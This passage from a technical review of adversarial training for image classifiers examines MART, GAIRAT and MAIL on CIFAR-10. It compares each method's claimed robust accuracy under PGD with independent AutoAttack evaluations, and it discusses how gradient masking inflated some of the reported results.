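When an unlabeled image is given a pseudo-label, a low $p_y(x)$ means that the robust model disagrees with the model that produced the label, so an image counted as "misclassified" may actually be classified correctly. The worked example with clean probabilities (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) had the larger loss, 4.49. If its label were a mistaken pseudo-label and the second class were correct, MART's large loss would push the model away from the correct answer. Ordinary adversarial training has a milder form of this problem, since its cross-entropy is also highest on such images. How much the problem matters depends on how accurate the pseudo-labels are.

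Zou and colleagues compared this version of MART with RST and with UAT++, another method for unlabeled data, using images from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Network and unlabeled images | Method | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-8, 100,000 | UAT++ | 86.04% | 59.41% |
| | RST | 88.24% | 59.60% |
| | MART | 86.68% | 61.88% |
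| WideResNet-28-10, 500,000 | UAT++ | 86.21% | 62.76% |
| | RST | 89.70% | 63.10% |
| | MART | 86.30% | 65.04% |

MART's robust accuracy was about two points higher than RST's in both settings, but its clean accuracy was 1.6 and 3.4 points lower. The clean accuracies fit the earlier point about label-based terms. RST is the only one of the three methods that applies cross-entropy to clean images, and it has the highest clean accuracy in both settings. UAT++ and MART apply their label-based terms to altered images, and their clean accuracies are within a point of each other. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the methods also differ in other ways, but MART's lower clean accuracy seems more likely to come from the lack of a cross-entropy term on clean images than from its treatment of misclassified images.

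The repository of Zou and colleagues includes the trained WideResNet-28-10 model and two models trained without the extra images, so other researchers could attack the same networks.

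## MART: claimed robust accuracy and independent evaluations

Wang, Zou and colleagues presented MART as a significant improvement on the state of the art. Their evidence on CIFAR-10 comes from three attacks at ε = 8/255: FGSM, PGD and CW. The CW attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, is PGD with the margin loss $z_{\max}-z_y$ in place of cross-entropy. They first compared five methods on a smaller network, apparently a ResNet-18:

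| Method | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD-20 | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 84.44% | 61.89% | 47.55% | 45.98% |
| MMA | 84.76% | 62.08% | 48.33% | 45.77% |
| Dynamic | 83.33% | 62.47% | 49.40% | 46.94% |
| TRADES | 82.90% | 62.82% | 50.25% | 48.29% |
| MART | 83.07% | 65.65% | 55.57% | 54.87% |

Dynamic is a version of adversarial training that solves the inner maximization more precisely as training goes on. On CIFAR-10, MART beat TRADES by 5.3 points under PGD-20 and 6.6 points under CW, with about the same clean accuracy. On MNIST, its lead over the next best method under PGD-20 was only 1.2 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to CIFAR-10 being harder, which may lead to more misclassified images during training.

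They then trained a WideResNet-34-10 and reported both the best and the last checkpoint:

| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, last | CW, best | CW, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 87.30% | 52.68% | 49.31% | 50.73% | 48.47% |
| TRADES | 84.22% | 56.40% | 53.16% | 51.98% | 51.12% |
| MART | 84.17% | 58.56% | 57.39% | 54.58% | 54.53% |

The paper emphasizes the last checkpoint, where MART leads TRADES by 4.2 points under PGD-20. At the best checkpoint the lead is 2.2 points, so about half of the 4.2-point lead comes from MART overfitting less. This helps anyone who trains to the end, but early stopping gives much of the same benefit with any loss. The best-checkpoint figures are slightly optimistic for every method, because Wang and colleagues took the highest test score separately for each attack.

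MART's highest PGD-20 score on CIFAR-10 was the 65.04% it reached with 500,000 unlabeled images.

### The baselines

Wang and colleagues say that they configured each baseline as in its original paper. For MMA they used a cap of 12/255, which was the least robust choice in the MMA paper against attacks of size 8/255. A cap of 32/255 scored 3.8 points higher there. Adding this difference to MMA's 48.33% gives about 52%, which would put MMA ahead of TRADES but behind MART. This estimate is rough because the networks and attacks differ between the papers. The low cap lowered MMA's score, but it probably doesn't explain MART's lead.

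The MART experiments used λ = 4 for TRADES, while the model that Zhang and colleagues released used 6. The lower value may have reduced TRADES's robust accuracy somewhat, but it can't account for a five-point gap. MART had the higher PGD-20 score at every λ tested from 0.5 to 50. On the WideResNet, the best TRADES score of 56.40% was also close to the 56.61% in the original TRADES paper.

The weakest baseline was ordinary adversarial training. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) introduced AWP, a method that perturbs the network's parameters as well as the images during training. It includes these results for the same architecture:

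| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | CW | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 86.07% | 56.10% | 54.19% | 61.40% | 52.60% |
| TRADES | 84.65% | 56.33% | 54.20% | 61.10% | 53.08% |
| MART | 84.17% | 58.56% | 54.58% | 58.90% | 51.10% |
| Ordinary adversarial training with AWP | 85.57% | 58.14% | 55.96% | 62.65% | 54.04% |
| TRADES with AWP | 85.36% | 59.27% | 57.07% | 63.85% | 56.17% |
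| MART with AWP | 84.43% | 60.68% | 56.37% | 62.75% | 54.23% |

Ordinary adversarial training scored 56.10% under PGD-20 here, 3.4 points more than in the MART paper. Under CW, the same baseline rose from 50.73% to 54.19%, and TRADES rose from 51.98% to 54.20%. MART's leads of 3.9 and 2.6 points under CW shrank to about 0.4 points each, even though the attack was no stronger. The comparison may be a little unfair to MART. Its clean, PGD-20 and CW scores match the MART paper to the second decimal, so they probably come from the original model rather than a new training run, which could have improved MART too.

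Small changes to training settings can matter as much as the loss. In their first comparison, Wang and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0035 for all methods. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* changed only the weight decay of TRADES, from 0.0002 to 0.0005, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 53.08% to 54.28%. Using the same settings for every method makes a comparison fairer, but those settings may still suit some losses better than others.

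### MART under stronger attacks

Ma and colleagues included a MART-trained WideResNet among their 17 defenses. These are some of their results at 8/255, where MD is their margin decomposition attack and the next column is an ordinary margin-loss attack that targets each wrong class in turn:

| Model | Clean accuracy | PGD | DLR, untargeted | MD, untargeted | Margin loss, each class | AutoAttack |
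|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.92% | 54.98% | 53.66% | 52.74% | 52.61% | 52.54% |
| Adversarial training, stopped early | 85.52% | 55.80% | 54.67% | 52.94% | 52.42% | 52.34% |
| MART | 83.62% | 55.84% | 52.90% | 51.50% | 51.00% | 50.94% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 87.25% | 45.32% | 51.22% | 44.70% | 44.67% | 44.45% |

Under PGD, MART has the highest score in the table and leads TRADES by 0.9 points. Under AutoAttack, it trails TRADES by 1.6 points and early-stopped adversarial training by 1.4. MART still scores 6.5 points higher than ordinary adversarial training, but early stopping alone raises the score by 7.9 points.

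Ma and colleagues either downloaded each model or retrained it with its official code, so the training recipes differ. MART's 1.6-point deficit is not much larger than the effect of changing the weight decay of TRADES. These results remove the main evidence that the MART loss is better than the TRADES loss, which was a lead under PGD and CW, but they don't prove that it is worse.

The AWP results show the same order, with MART's 51.10% under AutoAttack 1.5 points below ordinary adversarial training and 2.0 below TRADES. The TRADES figure may be slightly too high, because it equals the published result for the released TRADES model, which Croce and Hein tested at a perturbation limit of 0.031 instead of 8/255 (about 0.0314). With AWP added to both methods, MART is still 1.9 points behind TRADES under AutoAttack, but 1.4 points ahead under PGD-20.

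### The model trained with unlabeled images

The largest drop was for MART's strongest model. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, lists the released WideResNet-28-10 trained with unlabeled images at 56.29% under AutoAttack, 8.75 points below the claimed 65.04%. RST, the TRADES-based method for unlabeled data, lost much less with the same architecture:

| Model | Clean accuracy, MART paper | PGD-20, MART paper | Clean accuracy, RobustBench | AutoAttack, RobustBench |
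|---|---|---|---|---|
| RST | 89.70% | 63.10% | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| MART | 86.30% | 65.04% | 87.50% | 56.29% |

A lead of 1.9 points became a deficit of 3.2, and RST has the higher clean accuracy as well.

MART's clean accuracy differs by 1.2 points between the two sources, so the released checkpoint may not be the one in the paper. In *AutoAttack*, the code repository for their attack, Croce and Hein (2020) list the reported 65.04% beside the AutoAttack result of 56.29%, but warn that reported figures may come from other models or from part of the test set. Some of the 8.75-point drop could therefore be due to a different model. The leaderboard comparison with RST doesn't have this problem, because both AutoAttack figures come from the released models.

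The AutoAttack result looks sound. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench* that they run the standard evaluation independently of a model's authors, warn when it may be unreliable and record any lower figure from an outside attack. The MART entry has no such warning, and its best known robust accuracy matches the AutoAttack figure of 56.29%. The leaderboard's top model now reaches 73.71%, but it uses a far larger network and 300 million generated images, so the difference is weak evidence about the losses.

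Xingjun Ma and James Bailey, who co-wrote the MART paper, also co-wrote the paper on imbalanced gradients. In it, they and their colleagues come close to acknowledging MART's lower scores, though the paper isn't a formal reply to them. They report the 50.94% from AutoAttack and a nearly identical 50.89% from their own ensemble of attacks. But their summary of earlier defenses still describes MART as an improvement on TRADES, RST and UAT, even though all three score higher than MART in the paper's AutoAttack results. Only the comparison with TRADES is like-for-like, because RST and UAT use unlabeled images and the MART model in that test appears not to.

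### Why the checks for gradient masking passed

Wang and colleagues gave three reasons to think their results were not due to gradient masking. PGD-20 succeeded more often than FGSM. White-box attacks, which use the defended model's own gradients, succeeded more often than black-box attacks, which used perturbations made on a separately trained network. SPSA, which needs only the model's outputs, did not lower accuracy more than PGD did.

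These checks are good at finding gradients that are nearly useless to an attacker, but they are much less sensitive to gradients that let PGD find most adversarial examples but make it miss the rest. MART's gradients are of the second kind, since even AutoAttack lowers its accuracy by only five to nine points.

Comparisons of FGSM and PGD usually use cross-entropy as the loss for both attacks. Even if maximizing cross-entropy misses certain adversarial examples, PGD will still beat FGSM because its additional steps find more of the others.

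The black-box comparison was too easy to pass, because the transferred PGD-20 attack left MART with 82.70% accuracy on CIFAR-10, only 0.37 points below its clean accuracy. Nearly any working white-box attack lowers accuracy more than that. The transfer attacks on MMA, which drew on 31 other models, were a much harder test.

SPSA results could be falsely reassuring here, as they were for MMA, because SPSA still follows a loss. In the *RayS* (2020) tests of the Feature Scattering defense, the choice of loss mattered far more than access to gradients. With cross-entropy, robust accuracy was 72.8% under PGD-20 and 67.3% under a black-box attack. Switching to the margin loss lowered it to 57.2% with gradients and 55.3% without them. The RayS attack, which uses only the predicted class to search for the nearest decision boundary, reduced it to 44.5%.

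The AWP results suggest comparing the gap between SPSA and PGD accuracy across models, as well as checking whether SPSA is the stronger attack. Accuracy under SPSA was 5.3 points higher than under PGD-20 for ordinary adversarial training and 4.8 points higher for TRADES, but only 0.3 points higher for MART. MART passes the usual check because SPSA still didn't beat PGD, but PGD had lost nearly all of its normal advantage, a warning sign which the check doesn't detect. MART also had lower accuracy under SPSA than both other methods, as it does under AutoAttack. With AWP, the gap was 2.1 points for MART and about 4.5 for the other two.

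### Could evenly spread wrong-class probabilities explain the gap?

Training with boosted cross-entropy somewhat favors models that spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong classes. This could make PGD with cross-entropy less effective, for a reason that *RayS* describes in general terms. Suppose a ten-class model gives the true class a probability of 0.4 on two altered images. On the first, one wrong class has 0.39. On the second, all nine wrong classes have about 0.067 each. Cross-entropy is 0.916 in both cases, although only the first image is close to being misclassified. If MART models produce the second pattern more often, PGD could keep lowering the true class's probability without raising any one wrong class enough to overtake it.

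The gap between PGD and AutoAttack does seem to follow the loss. In each of these comparisons, it is at least twice as large for MART as for a model with the TRADES loss:

| Comparison | Gap for MART | Gap for the TRADES loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 4.9 points | 2.4 points |
| AWP paper, without AWP | 7.5 points | 3.3 points |
| AWP paper, with AWP | 6.5 points | 3.1 points |
| Unlabeled images (RST for the TRADES loss) | 8.8 points | 3.6 points |

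An accident of one checkpoint is therefore an unlikely explanation, even allowing for the doubt about the last row.

Targeted attacks provide a second clue. In tests by Ma and colleagues, MART's accuracy was about the same under PGD (55.84%) and CW (56.09%), but it fell to 51.00% when the margin loss was used to target each wrong class in turn. We would expect this drop if several wrong classes had similar scores and the leading one was often not the easiest to reach. But the pattern isn't specific to losses that encourage an even spread of scores across the wrong classes. Ordinary adversarial training had a larger drop, from 51.49% under CW to 44.67% under the targeted attack.

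The evidence on imbalanced gradients is also mixed. Ma and colleagues don't include MART among the six models they call susceptible, because MD lowered its accuracy by only 1.40 points, short of their two-point threshold. However, they also describe a susceptible model as one with a substantial difference between PGD and MD, and that difference is 4.34 points for MART, compared with 4.14 for MMA-32, which is one of the six. MART's gradient imbalance ratio was also higher than those of two of the six, though a high ratio doesn't by itself establish that PGD fails.

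MART's KL term is another possible explanation for the gap between its PGD and AutoAttack accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports a setting in which TRADES models with AWP on CIFAR-100 averaged 28.80% accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack and 10.05% under AutoAttack. PGD overestimated robustness in all ten training runs with that setting, and the paper suggests that small rugged areas of the loss surface cause PGD to fail. MART has a similar KL term and could share the problem. But the TRADES models have a smaller gap than MART on CIFAR-10, so the KL term alone doesn't explain the difference.

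PGD overstates MART's robustness more than it does TRADES's. Boosted cross-entropy may cause this by spreading probability across the wrong classes, but this is a conjecture based on the formula and its resemblance to label smoothing. The original ablation of boosted cross-entropy can't settle the question because it used only PGD-20. A repeat would also have to measure the wrong-class probabilities and the gap between PGD and AutoAttack.

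## GAIRAT: weighting examples by the number of attack steps they survive

Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) multiplies the whole adversarial loss of each image by a weight, whereas MART gives extra weight to uncertain images only in its KL term. The weight is large if PGD needs few steps to make the model misclassify the image, and close to zero if PGD fails. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) proposed the method in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (ICLR 2021).

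### The argument from limited capacity

Common image classifiers have enough parameters to fit all their unaltered training images but, according to Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, not enough to fit the altered copies as well. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, networks of several sizes hardly reached zero error on the altered training images after 100 epochs of adversarial training. Adding many more parameters lowered this error only by a small factor, and a larger ε raised it. At ε = 16/255, a ResNet-18 hardly reached zero error even on the unaltered images.

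They attribute this to the size of the region the network has to fit. Ordinary training fits single points, while adversarial training fits a whole neighborhood around each one. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and within 8/255 most of them can take 17 values, which gives roughly $17^{3072}$ possible images around each original. But a large region isn't necessarily hard to fit, since a constant function can fit a region of any size. The training error is better evidence of difficulty, though it depends on training time as well as capacity. As noted earlier, some networks have fitted almost all of their altered training images.

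Second, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues argue that images differ in importance. They call an image "attackable" if it lies close to the decision boundary and "guarded" if it lies far away. More images become guarded as training proceeds, and their number jumps when the learning rate first falls. If every image has equal weight, the guarded majority dominates the updates and the network learns little from the attackable images. They blame this imbalance for robust overfitting and conclude that a network with limited capacity should use it on images near the boundary.

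Zhang, Zhu and colleagues argue that cross-entropy's emphasis on difficult images is not enough in adversarial training. A model that trains on the highest-loss copy of every image learns to prevent high losses, so the size of the loss becomes a less reliable measure of an image's importance. They call this the blocking effect, and GAIRAT's explicit weights are meant to overcome it.

The two parts are in some tension, because a shortage of capacity should show up as underfitting, not robust overfitting. In the paper's ResNet-18 experiment, GAIRAT had a higher error than ordinary adversarial training on altered training images and a lower error on altered test images. This result is expected from a method that limits overfitting, whether or not capacity is scarce.

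### Counting attack steps

Measuring the distance to the boundary is expensive, as MMA training and DyART showed. GAIRAT uses a by-product of the attack instead. The geometry value κ is the smallest number of PGD steps that produces a misclassified copy of the image. It is computed during the ordinary attack with at most $K$ steps:

1. Start from the unaltered image with κ = 0.
2. Before each step, check whether the model classifies the current copy correctly. If it does, add 1 to κ.
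3. Take the PGD step, and continue until all $K$ steps are done.

An image that the model misclassifies from the start normally has κ = 0, and one that survives the whole attack has κ = $K$. The attack continues after its first success, so GAIRAT trains on the same strong adversarial examples as ordinary adversarial training. (If a copy flips back to the correct class during the attack, the count rises again and no longer equals the number of steps to the first error.)

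Zhang, Zhu and colleagues treat κ times the step size as an approximate distance to the boundary, but with their settings this can hold only up to a κ of about 5. Their step size is 0.007 and their perturbation limit is 0.031, so a pixel that keeps moving in one direction reaches the limit on the fifth step. A κ of 9 would correspond to a distance of 0.063, about twice the largest change allowed. Above about 5, κ measures how long PGD has to search within the limit, which depends on the attack as much as on the image.

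### From steps to weights

The weight for an image is

$$w=\frac{1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

where λ shifts the curve. A very large λ makes all the weights equal and recovers ordinary adversarial training. A lower λ reduces the weight of guarded images relative to attackable ones. The training algorithm divides each weight by the sum of the weights in the batch, so that they add up to 1.

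With λ = 0 and $K$ = 10, the settings for the main CIFAR-10 results, a batch of three images might look like this:

| κ | Weight before normalization | Normalized weight | Relative to equal weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9975 | 0.6661 | 2.00 times |
| 5 | 0.5000 | 0.3339 | 1.00 times |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.00003 | 0.00009 times |

The image that survives all ten steps gets about 1/22,000 of the weight of the one that survives two. Before normalization, the weight drops from above 0.98 for κ up to 3 to below 0.02 for κ of 7 or more. In a batch of 100 images where 60 have κ = 10 and 40 have κ = 2, the 60 together would receive less than 0.01% of the total weight.

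Early in training, the decision boundary is too crude for κ to mean much, so GAIRAT first weights all examples equally. In the main experiment, this burn-in period lasted 60 of the 120 epochs and ended when the learning rate first fell.

Misclassified images receive nearly the highest possible weight. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some could be outliers that it might be better to discard, but leave this possibility aside. GAIRAT thus treats misclassified images in the opposite way to MMA training, which trains on them unaltered.

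They also tried their weight inside MART. Using it in place of $1-p_y(x)$ on the KL term had little effect, but applying it to the cross-entropy part of the label-based term improved the PGD-20 score. That fits the worked examples for MART, where most of the emphasis on misclassified images came from boosted cross-entropy.

### The claims on CIFAR-10

The main experiment used a WideResNet-32-10, and the table gives the medians of five training runs per method. PGD+ is a stronger version of PGD with five random starts of 40 steps each.

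| Method and checkpoint | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training, best | 86.92% | 51.96% | 51.28% |
| GAIRAT, best | 85.75% | 57.81% | 55.61% |
| Ordinary adversarial training, last | 86.62% | 46.73% | 46.08% |
| GAIRAT, last | 85.49% | 53.76% | 50.32% |

At the last checkpoint, GAIRAT gained 7.0 points under PGD-20 and lost 1.1 points of clean accuracy. Less overfitting can't explain the whole gain, since GAIRAT also led by 5.9 points at the best checkpoint. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues presented these results as a challenge to the idea that robustness must reduce accuracy.

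The drop in GAIRAT's score from PGD-20 to PGD+ already gave some reason for caution. At the last checkpoint, GAIRAT lost 3.4 points, while ordinary adversarial training lost 0.7. At the best checkpoint, TRADES with GAIRAT's weights led plain TRADES by 6.9 points under PGD-20 but by only 2.4 under PGD+. However, large drops also occurred without reweighting. Friendly adversarial training (FAT), which stops the attack soon after it succeeds, lost 5.1 points at its best checkpoint.

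The paper also includes an AutoAttack score of 59.64%, which is easy to mistake for a result of the same method. It belongs to GAIR-RST, a model trained with 500,000 additional images and a different loss:

$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x),y)+\beta\Big[w\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x'),f(x)\big)+(1-w)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x'_{\mathrm{CW}}),f(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here β sets the strength of the KL terms, $x'$ comes from PGD and $x'_{\mathrm{CW}}$ comes from the CW attack. The two weights in brackets sum to 1 for every image, so a guarded image keeps its full share of the loss, and $w$ only sets how much each attack's altered copy counts. This removes GAIRAT's defining feature, which is to give guarded images almost no weight.

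Even so, GAIR-RST beat RST, the TRADES-based method with the same extra images, by only 0.11 points. RST scored 59.53%. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues note in their repository that they tested GAIR-RST at ε = 0.031, while the RST score is for the slightly larger limit of 8/255. A lead this small under a weaker attack is no evidence that the weights help.

### Multiplying the scores by ten

In March 2021, Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues tested the GAIRAT model trained on CIFAR-10 alone in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*. Their only change to PGD was to multiply the model's scores by a positive constant before the softmax. This changes the loss that the attack maximizes but not the model's predictions.

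With a multiplier of 10, GAIRAT's robust accuracy fell to 43.89% in one test and 43.27% in another. Both figures are more than six points below GAIRAT's lowest robust accuracy in the table, and they are also below the lowest figure for ordinary adversarial training, 46.08%.

The same multiplication weakened the attack on the two comparison models, one trained with ordinary adversarial training and the other with FAT. Of the three models, it strengthened PGD only against the GAIRAT model, which suggests that the scale of that model's scores is unusual.

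More PGD steps had not revealed the weakness. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had run attacks of 10 to 100 steps and found that the results converged. On OpenReview, the site that hosts the conference's reviews, they also suggested a 200-step attack, but Hitaj and colleagues found that it did not expose the problem either. More steps help an attack that is still making progress, but they can't correct a loss that points it in a poor direction.

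### How the scale of the scores affects the attack

The gradient of cross-entropy shows how the multiplier can matter. If the attacker multiplies all scores by $a$, the gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x\,\mathrm{CE}=a\sum_{k\neq y}p_k^{(a)}\,\big(\nabla_x z_k-\nabla_x z_y\big)$$

where $p_k^{(a)}$ is the probability of class $k$ after the multiplication. Each term in the sum is the direction that raises one wrong class relative to the true class. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the factor $a$ in front has no effect. The probabilities do have an effect, because they determine how the directions for the different wrong classes combine.

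Suppose a ten-class model gives one wrong class a score 0.3 higher than the other eight wrong classes, which are tied. The leading wrong class has $e^{0.3}/(e^{0.3}+8)$, or 14%, of the total weight in the sum, so the attack mostly pushes towards the eight classes less likely to overtake the true one. Multiplying the scores by 10 raises the difference to 3 and the leading class's weight to 72%, so the attack concentrates on the wrong class most likely to overtake the true one.

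Scores that are too large cause the vanishing gradients that led Croce and Hein to design the DLR loss. This could explain why the multiplier weakened the attack on the two comparison models. Cross-entropy attacks therefore work best within a certain range of score scales, and a model's scores can be too small or too large. The margin loss avoids this problem because multiplying the scores does not change the sign of its gradient.

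GAIRAT's scores may be small because of how it weights images. A network can lower cross-entropy on an image it already classifies correctly by widening the gap between the true class's score and the others. Ordinary adversarial training keeps widening this gap for the guarded images, but GAIRAT gives them almost no weight, so it does little to push their scores apart. Hitaj and colleagues inferred from their results that the reweighting biases the model towards certain images and produces a form of gradient masking. They measured the effect of the multiplier, but they did not train models with different weights to show that the weights cause the masking.

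Later measurements support part of this account. In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) plotted the logit margins of CIFAR-10 training images under attack. Ordinary adversarial training produced two peaks, one near zero for difficult images and one at large margins for easy ones. GAIRAT produced a single sharp peak near zero. Its weights had lowered the margins of the easy images without raising those of the difficult ones. These margins measure only the gap between the true class and the highest-scoring wrong class, whereas the combination of attack directions also depends on the gaps among the wrong classes.

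Kanai and colleagues instead regard the small margins as a cause of real vulnerability, because a small gap is easier for an attacker to close. A logit margin alone doesn't measure the distance to the boundary, so they also compared each margin with how fast the scores change around the image. By this comparison, most of the reweighting methods still had more images at risk than ordinary adversarial training did. The two explanations are compatible, because neglecting easy images could make the model less robust around them, and the small scores could keep PGD from finding the resulting errors.

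The original paper's comparison of weight functions is also consistent with the proposed mechanism. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tried a linear function, a sigmoid and the tanh function above. Since $(1+\tanh u)/2$ equals the sigmoid of $2u$, the tanh version is their sigmoid with twice the steepness. It gave the highest PGD-20 accuracy, and lowering λ raised that accuracy further. The model thus appeared more robust under PGD when guarded images received less weight. Repeating this comparison with AutoAttack, and recording the scale of the scores each time, would test the mechanism much more directly.

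### AutoAttack on models without extra data

Hitaj and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, but two later groups trained GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 alone and did. One was Kanai and colleagues. The other was Yang, Kong and Kim (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*. Both report averages over three training runs at ε = 8/255:

| Source and network | GAIRAT, clean | GAIRAT, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
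|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanai and colleagues, PreActResNet-18 | 78.7% | 37.7% | 81.6% | 48.0% |
| Kanai and colleagues, WideResNet-34-10 | 83.0% | 41.8% | 85.6% | 51.9% |
| Yang and colleagues, WideResNet-34-10 | 85.44% | 46.41% | 87.02% | 53.98% |

GAIRAT was between 7.6 and 10.3 points less robust than ordinary adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was also lower. Both groups were proposing rival methods, so they had little reason to tune GAIRAT well. But the deficits are many times larger than the variation between runs, and poor tuning would not easily explain the PGD scores. Yang and colleagues measured 67.27% for GAIRAT under PGD-20, well above the originally reported figure and nearly ten points above ordinary adversarial training. GAIRAT's accuracy was 20.9 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20, compared with 3.5 points lower for ordinary adversarial training. Yang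 and colleagues attribute GAIRAT's high PGD score to gradient masking.

The deficit extends beyond CIFAR-10. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, Yang and colleagues found that GAIRAT led ordinary adversarial training by 11 points under PGD-20 but trailed it by 9 points under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, GAIRAT trailed it under both attacks.

### The authors' response

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues concede part of the problem in the final version of their paper. They note in an appendix that the CW attack lowers the accuracy of both GAIRAT and ordinary adversarial training to around 40%, which leaves GAIRAT with no clear advantage. In the conclusion, they acknowledge that GAIRAT defends well against PGD but less well against some other attacks. They see this as a general limit of training against one attack and suggest training against more kinds.

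That explanation doesn't account for ordinary adversarial training, which also uses only PGD but keeps most of its robustness under AutoAttack. GAIRAT differs from it in the weights, so they must have something to do with the loss of robustness. On the front page of their repository, the authors invite others to attack their models. The page lists PGD scores for the models trained on CIFAR-10 alone and AutoAttack scores only for GAIR-RST, and it does not mention the evaluation by Hitaj and colleagues.

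*Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (Gao et al., 2021) found that reweighted models can do worse than unweighted ones against attacks not used in training, and argues that an image is safe only relative to a particular attack. GAIRAT treats an image that survives ten steps of PGD as safe and practically stops training on it, even if a targeted attack would succeed at once. This error could reinforce itself, because if training so little on an image leaves it with small scores and PGD with a poor direction, κ stays high and the weight stays near zero. Later methods replaced κ with continuous measures taken from the model's outputs. These are finer than a count of steps but still depend on the attack that produced the altered image.

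## MAIL, SOVR and ARoW: weights taken from the model's outputs

GAIRAT's poor results under AutoAttack could come from its step count, which may pick out the wrong images, or from its weights, which almost remove some images from training. Wang, Liu and colleagues suspected the step count, so in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* they proposed margin-aware instance reweighting learning (MAIL), which keeps GAIRAT's weighted loss but computes the weights from the model's predicted probabilities. Two later methods depart further from GAIRAT. SOVR gives vulnerable images a different loss instead of a larger weight, and ARoW weights only one part of the loss.

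### MAIL's objection to counting steps

A ten-step attack allows only eleven step counts. The highest count is especially ambiguous, because it covers images far from the boundary as well as images on which the attack almost fooled the model. The count also depends on the path the attack takes. In an example from Wang, Liu and colleagues, 50 steps of PGD failed to fool the model, so the image had a count of 50 and looked safe. But PGD had almost stopped making progress by the 14th step, and a version with momentum and an adjustable step size fooled the model at the 15th.

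MAIL replaces the count with a probability margin, which can take three forms:

- $\mathrm{PM}^{\text{nat}}$ is the probability margin on the unaltered image.
- $\mathrm{PM}^{\text{adv}}$ is the probability margin on the altered image at the end of the attack.
- $\mathrm{PM}^{\text{dif}}=p_y(x)-p_y(x'_\kappa)$ is the fall in the true class's probability after κ attack steps, where κ is GAIRAT's step count.

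The experiments mainly use the first two. $\mathrm{PM}^{\text{dif}}$ still depends on the step count, and it can also be misleading. If an attack lowers the true class's probability only from 0.95 to 0.94 over all its steps, $\mathrm{PM}^{\text{dif}}$ is 0.01. MAIL gives more weight to images with smaller margins, so this very safe image would get a large weight.

Wang, Liu and colleagues call their margins path-independent. For $\mathrm{PM}^{\text{adv}}$, this means only that two attacks that end at the same altered image give the same value. In the 50-step example, the model classifies PGD's final image correctly, so $\mathrm{PM}^{\text{adv}}$ would be positive even though a better attack succeeds. Only $\mathrm{PM}^{\text{nat}}$ doesn't depend on the attack. In the simplest version of MAIL, it gave an AutoAttack accuracy of 44.25%, about the same as the 44.10% with $\mathrm{PM}^{\text{adv}}$.

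### The sigmoid weight

The weight of an image is

$$w=\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(-\gamma(\mathrm{PM}-\beta)\big),\qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

where β is the margin at which the weight equals one half and γ sets how steeply the weight falls around that point. MAIL then rescales the weights in each batch so that they average 1. As in GAIRAT, there is a burn-in period first, here of 74 epochs.

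MAIL has three variants. MAIL-AT weights the cross-entropy of ordinary adversarial training, with γ = 10 and β = −0.5. MAIL-TRADES weights only the KL term of TRADES, and MAIL-MART weights only the boosted cross-entropy of MART. MAIL-TRADES and MAIL-MART both use γ = 2 and β = 0.

Suppose the first class is correct and the attack leaves it with a probability of 0.4, against 0.5 for the leading wrong class. The margin is −0.1. In MAIL-AT, the weight before rescaling is sigmoid(−10 × 0.4) = sigmoid(−4), or about 0.018. In a batch with two other images, the rescaled weights would be:

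| Probabilities under attack | Margin | MAIL-AT | MAIL-TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.85, 0.05) | −0.75 | 2.94 | 1.57 |
| (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | −0.10 | 0.06 | 1.05 |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.70 | 0.00002 | 0.38 |

MAIL-AT gives 98% of the total weight to the image on which the attack succeeds most easily. The image closest to the boundary gets about one-fiftieth as much, even though the method's stated purpose is to emphasize such images. Some of the images with the lowest margins will be mislabeled, and Wang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that MAIL may be more sensitive to label errors than ordinary adversarial training.

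MAIL-TRADES varies its weights much less than MAIL-AT. Its largest possible weight is 7.4 times its smallest, whereas in MAIL-AT the ratio exceeds three million. MAIL-TRADES also keeps an unweighted cross-entropy term on every clean image, so no image drops out of training.

### MAIL under AutoAttack

Wang, Liu and colleagues trained each model five times on CIFAR-10. The table gives average accuracies at 8/255 for a ResNet-18, with AutoAttack results for a WideResNet-32-10 in the last column.

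| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD-100 | CW | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 84.86% | 48.91% | 51.61% | 44.90% | 48.46% |
| GAIRAT | 83.22% | 54.81% | 39.86% | 33.35% | 40.30% |
| MAIL-AT | 84.52% | 55.25% | 48.88% | 44.22% | 47.10% |
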